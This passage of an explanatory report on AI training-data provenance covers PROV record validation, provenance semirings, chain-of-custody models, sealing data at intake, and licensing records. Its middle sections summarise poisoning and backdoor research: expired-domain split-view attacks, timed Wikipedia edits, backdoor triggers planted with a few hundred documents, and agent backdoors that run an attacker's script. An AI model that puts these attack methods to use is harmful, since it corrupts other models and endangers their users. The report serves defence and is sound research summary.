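Software that records provenance is easiest to build when a single automated system does all the work on the data. Missier's example of provenance capture in regular use is DataONE, a US repository for earth science data. It records provenance automatically when researchers run certain scripts on its files. Labelling and editing by hand are harder to cover because the software records only what people do through its interface. Records that several organisations keep separately also tend to arrive as fragments, which may be incomplete or contradict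 each other.

### One impossible history and one plausible lie

Cheney and colleagues set out rules for deciding whether a PROV record is valid, by which they mean consistent. There are four kinds:

- Uniqueness rules require the statements about one thing to agree. A record can't give the same filtering run two different start times.
- Ordering rules require events to fit some possible sequence. An activity can't use a file before another activity has generated it.
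- Type rules work out what each name refers to from the statements that contain it, so that anything an activity used counts as an entity.
- Impossibility rules forbid certain combinations, such as one name for both an entity and an activity, or a member of an empty collection.

A program checks the ordering rules by listing every "before" relation that the statements imply and looking for a loop. The most useful rule for datasets is that if *B* derives from *A*, then *A* was generated strictly before *B*.

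Suppose the engineer notices that deduplication has improved 500 texts, copies them back into `clean` under the same file name, and adds one more line:

```
wasDerivedFrom(clean, unique)
```

The record already contains `wasDerivedFrom(unique, clean)`, so `clean` would have to be both older and newer than `unique`, and the checker rejects the record. The error arose because the engineer used one name for two versions of a file, and calling the later version `clean2` would fix it. If the error went uncaught, an auditor who opened `clean` would find a file that the filter never produced.

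A record with a wrong date is usually still valid. For example, someone could record that filtering generated `clean` in May and that deduplication used it in March. Cheney and colleagues ignore clock times when they check the order of events, because computers in different places may have unsynchronised clocks. Software may flag the dates as suspicious, but it doesn't have to.

The check is practical because the standard method's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the record. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides built ProvValidator, an online service that runs the check. The W3C recommends checking but doesn't require it.

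Now suppose the engineer downloaded the magazine archive from a file-sharing site instead of getting it from the publisher, but still wrote `wasAttributedTo(s3, publisher)`. The record passes validation because its nineteen statements are consistent with one another. A companion W3C document shows that valid records correspond to satisfiable logical theories, meaning that some possible history would make every statement true, though not necessarily the history that happened. The documentation for the software library prov similarly describes a PROV record as someone's account, and notes that two people can give conflicting accounts that are both valid.

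Adding a hash to the entry for `s3` would not expose the lie. PROV lets people attach their own attributes to an entity but doesn't define what they mean, so a checker only compares statements with each other and never opens the file. A separate program could recompute the hash, but that would only confirm the true claim that `s3` is the file the engineer registered.

The publisher's own account might expose the engineer's false entry. PROV can hold several accounts in named bundles, and because a bundle is itself an entity, the record can also include who wrote it and when. But the validity rules apply to each bundle separately. If a contractor's bundle has `clean` deriving from `unique` and the developer's has `unique` deriving from `clean`, both pass, and so does the document that contains them. To find the loop, an auditor has to make sure that both accounts use the same names for the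 same files, then merge them. PROV also has no statement for "we did not supply this", so the auditor would have to compare the record with the publisher's list of deliveries. If the engineer had signed the entry, the auditor would at least know whose key was used.

### The algebra of withdrawn permission

If the news site withdraws its permission, the developer can't tell from the PROV graph which texts to remove. A text with one arrow to the forum and one to the news site might have existed in full on both sites, in which case the developer can keep it, or it might have needed material from each, in which case the developer must remove it.

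Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, worked out an algebra that keeps these cases apart. They were studying databases, where a query combines rows from several tables and someone may want to know which rows an answer depends on. Several existing methods, including one for counting duplicate rows and another for handling uncertain ones, turned out to be the same calculation on different values. The values in each method form a commutative semiring, a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the rules of school arithmetic:

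- The order and grouping of terms make no difference.
- *a*·(*b* + *c*) = *a*·*b* + *a*·*c*.
- *a* + 0 = *a*, *a*·1 = *a* and *a*·0 = 0.

Green and colleagues label each input row with a symbol, and a query combines these symbols into a polynomial. The polynomials form a semiring, a structure with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. Addition represents alternative ways to derive a result, and multiplication represents inputs used together. A union of two tables adds the symbols of identical rows, and a join multiplies the symbols of the rows it combines from each table. A filter multiplies by 1 if a row passes and by 0 if it fails.

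In the small pipeline, one symbol per source is enough. Suppose both sites carried the same soup recipe and deduplication reduced the copies to one. The text's provenance is s1 + s2. For a bread recipe, the forum had only the ingredients and the news site only the method, so the software merged them into one text with provenance s1·s2. The developer now sets s2 to zero:

soup: s1 + s2 becomes s1 + 0 = s1

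bread: s1·s2 becomes s1·0 = 0

The soup recipe remains because the forum's copy is enough by itself. The bread recipe's provenance drops to zero, as does that of a news report that appeared only on the news site. A magazine essay that the mixing recipe includes twice has provenance s3 + s3 = 2·s3 and is unaffected.

An older method, why-provenance, records the set of inputs that contributed to each text. The soup and the bread would both get {s1, s2}, so a developer relying on this method would have to delete both recipes or risk keeping one that depends on the news site. Green and colleagues illustrate this limitation with two database rows. In slides from the same year, they give deletion propagation, which means working out what else must be deleted when an input is deleted, as one of their reasons for developing the algebra.

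The polynomials can also be used to count copies. If the forum had two copies of the soup recipe and the news site had three, substituting 2 for s1 and 3 for s2 gives 5, the number of copies before deduplication. Green and colleagues prove that substituting values into the finished polynomials gives the same result as running the query on those values from the start. A developer can therefore process the data once and handle each later withdrawal by substitution, which takes much less computation than filtering a billion texts again.

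This works for exact duplicates, but deduplication software usually removes near-copies too. If it kept the news site's wording of the soup recipe, the surviving s1 refers to a slightly different text that the developer may have thrown away. To benefit from the result, the developer has to keep the original crawls, or at least the discarded versions.

The 2007 algebra also does not cover the removal of test questions, because the rule "keep this text unless it appears in the test" uses negation, and the algebra handles only queries without it. Later work adds paired symbols, one for an item's presence and one for its absence.

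### Learned filters and model-written text

The filter in these examples applies a fixed test, such as "longer than 200 words". Many developers instead use a classifier, a small model trained on examples to recognise good writing. Suppose the developer trained one on 500,000 labelled pages, *c*₁ to *c*₅₀₀₀₀₀. If a forum post passes, the algebra multiplies its provenance by 1, so the post's provenance doesn't record those pages. The news site's articles could have been the examples of good writing among them. Setting s2 to zero would then remove the articles from the dataset but keep all the forum posts that the classifier chose for resembling them.

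The developer could include the labelled pages in the product, so that the post's provenance becomes

s1·*c*₁·*c*₂·…·*c*₅₀₀₀₀₀

Now withdrawing any single page deletes the post, along with everything else that passed the filter. This is usually the wrong result, because retraining the classifier without one page would rarely change its decision on a particular post. The algebra can express that an input was needed or was one of several alternatives, but not that it made a tiny difference.

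Text written by a model has the same problem on a larger scale. If a model trained on a billion documents writes an arithmetic exercise, the exercise's full provenance is a product of a billion symbols, one for each document. Withdrawing any one document would therefore delete all the text the model ever wrote.

A more practical record gives the model one symbol, *m*, and keeps the history of its training separately. In PROV, the model is an entity that a writing activity used. Setting *m* to zero then removes everything the model wrote, which is what a developer wants on learning that the model was poisoned. No record can show which of the billion documents shaped the exercise, because that kind of influence has to be tested by experiment. The same is true of the documents that shaped a trained model as a whole. The algebra is therefore useful up to the point where a learned system makes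 a choice or writes a text, but after that it can only record which system was used.

### When a missing entry means something

A single statement in a PROV record can support an inclusion claim, which is a claim that a given item was in the data. An exclusion claim, that the item was not in the data, is harder to support. The record for `training`, for example, lists a forum, a news site and one licensed magazine. A rival magazine isn't listed, but it can't conclude from this that its articles are absent from `training`.

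PROV treats whatever a record leaves out as unknown. Moreau and Missier list three members of an example collection and add that it "may have other members". The core model can mark a collection as empty, but it can't mark a list of members as complete. Similarly, Cheney and colleagues explain that if a record names no plan for an activity, either there was no plan or nobody identified it.

Semirings use the opposite convention. Every possible text has a value, and any text that isn't in the table has the value 0. Under this convention, a text whose polynomial is just s1 does not depend on s2. But the convention only assumes that the table is complete. If an engineer forgot to enter a source, the arithmetic will give a wrong answer with no sign that anything is missing.

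An exclusion claim therefore needs both a record and a reason to believe the record is complete. An auditor can supply that reason for a single file. The developer gives the auditor the training file and a list of the hashes of its texts, and the auditor checks that the Merkle root computed from the file's texts matches the one computed from the list. Comparing counts is a cruder test, but it can still catch mistakes. If the list has 1,000,000 entries and the file holds 1,000,400 texts, the list is incomplete.

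Even a complete list of texts can omit part of a text's history. A forum user might have pasted in one of the rival's articles, and the record would accurately give the forum as its source. The auditor can therefore support only the exclusion claim "this exact text is not in this file", which is much narrower than "we did not use your work".

### Which claims survive mixing

Manufacturers have dealt with mixing for much longer than AI developers have. A chocolate maker may buy both certified and ordinary cocoa, and once they are in the same vat nobody can separate them. ISO 22095, *Chain of custody* (2020), defines five models for such cases. ISO wrote it for materials and products, so applying it to datasets is an analogy, but the analogy shows how a claim that holds for one source can fail for a mixture.

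Each model protects some specified characteristic. In the table, the characteristic is that the developer has a licence for the text.

| Model | What the custodian may mix | What the developer can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Nothing from outside a single source | Every text is licensed and came from this publisher |
| Segregated | Licensed texts from several sources | Every text is licensed |
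| Controlled blending | Licensed and other texts, in a known proportion | 30 per cent of the texts in this dataset are licensed |
| Mass balance | Licensed and other texts, in proportions that vary between datasets | On average, 30 per cent of the texts in these datasets are licensed |
| Book and claim | Anything, because the certificates move separately from the texts | Somewhere, somebody supplied as much licensed text as this developer claims credit for |

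BSI (2020), the British standards body, ranks chain of custody models by strength. A custodian may use the same model as its supplier or a weaker one, but not a stronger one. If a broker sells a blend that is 30 per cent licensed, later paperwork cannot make it a segregated dataset.

ISO distinguishes two kinds of buyer expectation. An item-based expectation is that the particular goods received have the stated characteristic, and a market-based one is that the market as a whole delivers it. Book and claim meets only market-based expectations. iTeh's *Chain of custody*, a catalogue entry for the part of the standard on this model, gives electricity grids as a typical use. Someone who buys green electricity doesn't mind which electrons arrive, as long as a wind farm fed enough power into the grid.

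Averages are little use against the three failures of AI data, because all three concern particular items. A dataset in which 99.9 per cent of the texts contain no test questions is still contaminated if the other 0.1 per cent contain the whole test. The 200 poisoned answers among 200,000 in the earlier example also made up 0.1 per cent. A photographer whose pictures were used without permission has the same complaint whether they made up 70 per cent of the dataset or one part in a million. For licensing and contamination, a developer needs at least a segregated dataset. For poisoning, preserving identity as well is better because it lets the developer remove a bad source entirely.

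Market-based claims are useful for paying people. If publishers share a fee according to how much text each supplied, nobody needs to know which article ended up in which batch.

Unlike cocoa beans, texts can each carry a label, so a custodian can mix a billion of them and later pick out every text from the news site. Polynomials such as s1 + s2 are labels of this type. The mixture doesn't meet ISO's definition of identity preservation, which requires physical separation, but it supports the same claims for as long as the labels last. Many pipelines discard the labels at the mixing step to save space. The developer then can't trace each text to its source, just as a chocolate maker can't trace mixed cocoa.

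ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), in its part on mass balance, describes processes in which products made from certified inputs can't be distinguished from the rest, although the quantity of certified input is known. Training a model is much the same. The developer may know that 30 per cent of the training texts were licensed, but can't identify which part of the model came from them.

ISO also forbids organisations to rely on ISO 22095 alone to support a claim about a product. To show that the cocoa was grown without child labour, somebody has to inspect the farm, and the chain of custody system only carries the result of that inspection along with the cocoa. For a dataset, the equivalent of the inspection result would be evidence that the publisher had the right to license the archive.

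### Standards in progress

Standards bodies were working on at least three other documents about data provenance in 2026. The public information about them includes no requirement to prove an entry.

OASIS's Data Provenance Metadata 1.0 is a first committee draft, dated 7 May 2026. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presents it as a standard way to track the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data. The draft includes machine-readable schemas so that software can check a dataset's origin and intended use without a person reading the documentation. Its stated objectives, which concern how data is described, are to be readable across platforms and jurisdictions, to fit into existing tools and to standardise metadata.

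A small committee that began in January 2025 wrote the draft. Bobbitt (2026), in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, called the vote that released it for public comment. The committee had eight voting members, including employees of Cisco and IBM. Six voted yes, and five yes votes were needed. The comment period closed on 12 June 2026.

ISO/IEC 5181 is titled "Data provenance". *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a final draft, the stage before publication, in an edition dated July 2026. It comes from the international committee on security controls and services. Security standards often deal with people who falsify records, so this one is the most likely of the three to require evidence. But the catalogue entry doesn't give the requirements, so it is unclear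 whether the standard requires proof of a dataset's history or only a description. The text costs €182 or more.

The newest project is a 12-month pilot that NISO, a US standards organisation for libraries and publishing, announced in October (NISO, 2026). It aims to develop a minimum set of metadata for scholarly material in AI systems, and it covers what a system looks up when it answers a question, not its training data. When a chatbot answers from a journal article, the reader may never visit the publisher's site, so the publisher loses the usage figures that show what the article is worth to readers. The metadata is meant to describe where the retrieved material came from and who should get credit for it, but the fields don't exist yet.

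## Sealing data at collection, and the poisoning a seal misses

The first entry in a PROV record can be false, so someone has to link the record to the actual files. It is best to do this at collection, with a hash and a signature. These expose later changes, but they don't protect against a web page that was already harmful when it was crawled.

### Six steps at intake

Suppose a developer is crawling a billion web pages that average 100 kilobytes each. A careful intake would go like this:

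1. Record the address, the time, the collector and the server's response. The collector here is the crawler, with its version and network address, because a website can send different pages to different visitors. The response shows whether the server sent the article or an error notice. These details let the developer trace a bad page to its source. At 500 bytes a page, they take up 500 gigabytes.
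2. Keep the raw copy exactly as the server sent it. If the developer screens a page in March and trains on a fresh download in June, the page may have changed in between, whereas a stored copy stays the same. Raw copies also contain details that text extraction can discard, such as the name and date beside a comment. They need 100 terabytes, and storing them can raise copyright and privacy problems.
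3. Hash the raw copy before anyone processes it, so that later tampering shows. The hashes take 32 gigabytes. A processor core that hashes 500 megabytes a second would need about 56 hours, and a few dozen cores could finish in an afternoon.
4. Sign the batch. The collector puts the hashes and the details from step 1 into a Merkle tree and signs the root. This guards against an employee who alters a page and then replaces its hash. The main expense is keeping the signing key away from the people who handle the data.
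5. Quarantine the batch and screen it. Software looks for spam, malicious code and odd patterns while the pages wait outside the training pool. This is the only step that can catch poison the publisher put there. A classifier that takes 10 milliseconds a page would need 116 days on one processor. A person who spent a minute on each page would need 1,900 years, so people can check only samples. The developer also loses time, and loses the good pages that the filters reject.
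6. Admit the pages that pass. A named person or program signs the decision and lists the filters used, so that nobody can slip in an unscreened file unnoticed. The entry costs almost nothing, but the rule works only if staff have no other way into the training pool. A developer that wants to train on undeclared data can simply bypass intake, and catching that takes a different kind of proof.

Apart from storing the raw copies, sealing a billion pages is cheap. Screening them is expensive and, on current evidence, unreliable.

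### When a picture changes after the dataset lists it

Many image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of including the image files. LAION-400M, for instance, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures. Publishers use this format because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Years can pass between the listing and a download, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit the delay.

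In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a web address after a dataset has listed it, so later users get a different picture from the one the dataset's maintainers saw. An attacker can do this easily by buying a domain whose owner has stopped paying for it.

To find out how much of each dataset an attacker could buy control of, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, then checked which expired domains were for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

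The researchers also bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each one with "not found". Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

The researchers replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, on their own machines. A model trained on the result misclassified a chosen picture in 60 per cent of attempts. In another version of the attack, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

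A hash stops split-view poisoning if the maintainers compute it from the original picture. If the domain's new owner swaps the picture, the hash no longer matches and the downloader discards the file. By the 2024 version of the paper, maintainers had added hashes to six of the datasets, including LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues had also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

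Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes. Publishing hashes is also useless if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them.

### Harmless changes also break the seal

Websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode pictures, each of which changes the file's hash. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of captioned images, from 2018. When they downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million changes were probably harmless, but a developer who insisted on matching hashes would have to discard all of those pictures and train on a third of the original dataset.

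A perceptual hash would save most of them, because it stays the same or nearly so when a picture changes only slightly. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to have the right perceptual hash, so it can't replace SHA-256 as a defense against deliberate tampering. Keeping the raw copy is better because nobody has to download the picture again, though publishers who can distribute only addresses can't do this.

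It also matters when the hashes are computed. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains hosting its images to expire. By the time the dataset was released in August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought expired domains holding 0.1 per cent of its images. If maintainers wait until release to compute the hashes, they may hash images that an attacker has already substituted.

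### Edits timed to a snapshot

Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. English Wikipedia made these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month when Carlini and colleagues studied it. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in one. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes the edit just before the snapshot reaches the article, so the snapshot keeps it even if editors undo it soon afterwards.

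The timing was predictable because the software copied articles in order and at a steady rate. If it reached an article nine hours into one snapshot, it would reach the same article about nine hours into the next. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour, on average. They also found that, over 18 months of edit history, about 32 per cent of reversions took longer than an hour.

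They combined the two to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves, and the calculation leaves out defences such as limits on how fast one person can edit, so the real figure would be lower. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, partly because smaller snapshots are more predictable.

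A hash can't reveal poisoning that happened before the data was hashed. Suppose an attacker adds a false sentence to an article at 2.00, the snapshot copies the article at 2.20, and an editor removes the sentence at 3.10. The snapshot still contains the false sentence when it is hashed. Every later download will match the hash because it is the same file the publisher released.

If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would usually have to keep a bad edit in place for much longer. Wikipedia could also hold the snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending that wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. A developer can get some of the same benefit by checking, during quarantine at intake, which edits Wikipedia's editors have since undone. An edit subtle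 enough to fool the editors would still survive.

Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to its snapshots.

### What the security agencies advise

In May 2025, the NSA (2025) and five partner agencies, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, built on this research in their guidance *AI Data Security*. The guidance relies on Carlini and colleagues for its account of the attack, but still describes Wikipedia's snapshots as taken at known times.

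For datasets that list web addresses, the agencies tell curators to attach a hash to every raw item and to download the data again periodically to check for changes. Users should check the hashes and discard any item that fails. An organisation that takes in a dataset should check it for malicious or inaccurate material and sign it digitally.

The data then goes into a signed, append-only database, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If an engineer crops a picture and wants to keep the result, the cropped version becomes a new entry, and the engineer signs the change. The agencies recommend this kind of database "where feasible", since an organisation may need to delete older material. It may also have to delete an item whose owner has withdrawn permission, so a strict ban on deletion would be hard to keep.

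Before a training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the NSA advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database. This rule is stricter than the courts are because it allows no gap, so a failing disk could stop a run just as an attacker could. Keeping a separate hash for each file would make the audit much shorter.

According to the guidance, freely crawled pages have "no original curated views to which cryptographic hashes can be attached". A developer can hash its own raw copy, as in the intake procedure, but a match proves only that the page hasn't changed since the crawler saw it. Legitimate pages can also change completely from one week to the next, so a big change is a weak warning sign.

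The agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites. They recommend that organisations without the resources to vet crawled data avoid it until better safeguards exist. Few developers of large language models could avoid crawled data, because it makes up most of their training text. The agencies call filtering out malicious material a "best-effort endeavor" and think it impractical for now to prescribe precise methods.

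### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack it studied needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is. This makes filtering harder than it would be if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. If that share were 0.1 per cent, poisoning a dataset of a billion documents would take a million bad ones, and somebody might notice.

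They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger phrase and several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of gibberish. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Larger models got more clean data, as is usual, with the 13-billion-parameter models training on 260 billion tokens. The researchers repeated every combination three times.

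With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In those largest models, the poison came to 420,000 tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset to adjust a model's behaviour. Here the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

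In these experiments, mixing more clean data in with the poison made little difference. This undercuts the agencies' suggestion, in guidance published five months earlier, to add clean data so that it outnumbers the poison. Training on clean data after the poison did weaken one backdoor, though slowly.

The figure of 250 comes from a simple attack that makes a model produce nonsense. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Later work suggests that the number varies considerably. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 fine-tuning examples were enough to make models of up to 8 billion parameters more likely to comply with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a model secretly call a software tool. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples,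 even when those made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample. It found that the success of a subtler attack on a model's opinions depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, and that screening didn't reliably stop the attack.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger called for a certain command, which would download and run an attacker's script.

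The backdoor survived, and when poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or about 500,000 short documents, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily come up in normal work. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests without the trigger, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

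With a rare string as the trigger, the success rate fell to 10.5 per cent, and in a single run with 2,500 documents it was 1.4 per cent. A few hundred documents can therefore plant a crude backdoor in a raw model, but there is much weaker evidence that so few could plant a dangerous one in a finished agent.

### Poison with a perfect custody record

An attacker still has to get the documents into the dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied doing this by posting comments on other people's websites, which requires no expired domains or careful timing. They simulated the attack on stored copies of pages, without posting anything.

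Their estimate multiplies three probabilities. Of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, 3.4 per cent had comments. When the researchers replaced real comments with their own, 71.9 per cent of the replacements survived text extraction. The usual filters for format, language and quality then let through 5.5 per cent of the pages that remained:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 per cent of attempts would therefore reach the training data. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need only about 6,300 tries, if the next crawl returned to those pages.

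The comparison with the 250-document result favors the attacker, though, because 250 comments would contain far less poison than 250 documents. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. However, Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one page into a dataset can make the page longer.

It is also unclear whether larger models resist poisoning better. Graf and colleagues used comment-style text to make small models favour one company over another, and then trained the models as assistants. Afterwards, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the backdoor grew stronger as model size increased.

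Every poisoned comment in this attack would pass the first four intake steps, because the address is real, the time is right, the raw copy is exactly what the server sent, and the signature is valid. The agencies' idea of trusting only what appears on many websites might even backfire, because automated posting makes it easy to repeat a claim across them.

The remaining defence is to screen the data for poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of several filters on 5,140 maths examples, of which 100 were poisoned. Most versions of the filters caught none of the poisoned examples. The best version missed more than half of them and scored 0.378 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that were actually poisoned. The test used one small dataset and carefully disguised poison, so filters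 may do better against cruder attacks. But a filter that removed 90 per cent of 2,500 poisoned documents would still leave 250.

### What custody adds once someone finds the poison

A custody record can't prevent this kind of poisoning, but it makes the clean-up easier. In the earlier example of the poisoned tutorials, once someone notices the insecure password check, the developer can search the training data for the rare function name, then use each matching tutorial's intake record to find and remove everything else from the same site.

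Comments are harder to trace because they are scattered across thousands of legitimate websites. Removing those sites entirely would lose a lot of good text and still miss any sites the search didn't find. The raw copies are more useful here because they may show that the same username posted all the comments, or that they all appeared in the same week. Those details may be missing from the extracted text.

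Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can examine the data and the model afterwards. A developer that deletes its raw data to save 100 terabytes of storage loses part of that advantage.

Poisoned data is easier to remove from a dataset than its effects are to remove from a model. If the developer has recorded what each text was derived from, it can delete the poisoned pages and everything made from them, as with the withdrawn recipes in the earlier example. Removing what a model has already learned from those texts would require retraining it from scratch. Continuing to train it on clean data takes less compute, but Souly and colleagues found that this weakened their backdoor only gradually. The custody record is therefore more useful for keeping the poison out of the next model than for repairing the current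 one.

Accountability depends on who supplied the data. If a contractor signed for the poisoned examples, the developer can question that person and recheck their other batches. Contractors who know this may be less inclined to poison data. An anonymous commenter has little to fear. Data vendors fall between the two. The NSA advises customers to ask vendors for a formal certificate that their data is free of *known* compromised material. A vendor could honestly sign one without having searched thoroughly, but the certificate gives the customer something to hold the vendor to.

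Developers can also use records of origin to make decisions at intake. Hu and colleagues argue that the source of the training text is part of an agent's security, and suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous text less weight. To do this for comments, a developer has to record which parts of a page came from the comment section. This approach would leave less training text, and a trusted site can still publish something harmful. Hu and colleagues think checking the commands an agent is about to run is the more practical defence.

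### What signed media credentials add

The intake record starts when the crawler arrives, but some media files already carry signed metadata about their earlier history. This metadata, called Content Credentials, can record who made a picture, what tools they used and how it was edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an industry standard for Content Credentials, and the NSA recommends them for tracking where media and other data came from.

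For a dataset, their main benefit is that the chain can start with the photographer or publisher instead of the crawler. They could also help with harmless edits. If a newspaper resizes a photograph and signs a record of the edit, a developer has a reason to accept the new version even though its hash has changed. Some of the 1.8 million altered pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M might have been usable if their websites had done this.

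The NSA acknowledges in its guidance that credentials don't show that content is true or safe. An attacker can make a poisoned picture, sign it with their own key and publish it with valid credentials. A missing credential is also weak evidence against a file, because honest people publish files without one and websites may strip the metadata when they process uploads. A developer could hinder anonymous attackers by admitting only pictures signed by publishers it already trusts, but it would have to give up the unsigned ones.

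## Establishing the right to use each item

An intake record can show where a copy came from, when it arrived, and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the developer had a right to it. If an engineer downloads a novel from a pirate site, notes the address and time, hashes the file and signs the entry, the chain of custody is faultless, but the copy is still pirated and the record would mostly support the novelist's case in court.

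Owning a lawful copy of a work doesn't give the owner the right to use it in every way. Someone who buys a paperback can read it or resell it, but can't print and sell copies. So a developer needs to know how it got each item and what allows it to train on that item, and the answers may be in different documents.

### What a rights entry needs

A custody record can hold those answers in a rights entry attached to the item's hash. Here is one for a single photograph:

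| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Address of the page on a photo-sharing site, downloaded on 14 March |
| Rights holder | The uploader, who stated on the page that she took the picture |
| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution, version 4.0, with a stored copy of the text |
| Legal ground relied on | The licence |
| Opt-out signals | None in the site's crawler instructions or on the page, both saved on 14 March |
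| Permitted uses | Any, including commercial use, with credit to the photographer |
| Later withdrawal or complaint | 2 June: a news agency reported that the picture was its own |

If the agency is right, the uploader had no right to grant a licence. The entry shows that the developer relied on her statement, which may reduce what it owes, but under US law good faith doesn't make an infringing copy lawful.

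The entry includes the licence's text because a link can break or later lead to different terms. It lists the legal ground separately because developers often have no licence and rely instead on an exception in copyright law, such as fair use in the United States. A court may later reject that claim. A signature on the entry shows who judged the use to be lawful and when, which the broad summaries under the disclosure laws do not, but the judgement may still be wrong.

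Storing rights records for a billion items takes 300 gigabytes at 300 bytes an entry, because the developer needs only one copy of each licence. Finding out who owns the items costs more, and for anonymous forum posts it may be impossible.

### How a licence gets lost

Many developers rely on the licence label that comes with a dataset instead of establishing their right to use each item. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited these labels in 44 collections of fine-tuning text, containing 1,858 separate datasets. Legal and AI experts chose widely used collections and traced each dataset back to its sources. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 per cent of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50 per cent. The wrong labels were often more permissive than the licence the dataset's makers had chosen.

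The sample wasn't random, so these rates may not hold for obscure datasets. The audit covered popular datasets, which companies are likely to download, but not raw web crawls.

A dataset can get the wrong licence label without anyone lying. Suppose a university team releases 20,000 questions and answers for non-commercial use only. A second team merges them with 41 other datasets, about the average size of a collection in the audit, and writes software to convert them all to one format. It releases the software under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. A volunteer then uploads the whole collection to a sharing platform, finds a single box for the licence, and enters "Apache 2.0". A company that searches the platform for commercially usable data will find the 20,000 questions.

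Every hash made since the upload will match, so checking hashes will not reveal the mistake. It arose because someone applied the software's licence label to the data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* found that people increasingly use software licences for datasets. If each question had kept its own rights entry through the merger, the company's software could have excluded the questions restricted to non-commercial use and used the rest.

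### One novel, bought and pirated

Anthropic had at least six copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*. Five came from pirate libraries, and at least one was a scan of a print copy that Anthropic had bought. Bartz and two other authors sued. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated pirated copies differently from scans of purchased ones, although the story was the same.

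Anthropic began collecting books in early 2021 with Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. It added at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) that June and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror a year later. From 2024 it also spent many millions of dollars on print books, which contractors cut up, scanned and threw away. All these copies went into a central library, and engineers selected books from it to train different models.

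Alsup ruled separately on each use:

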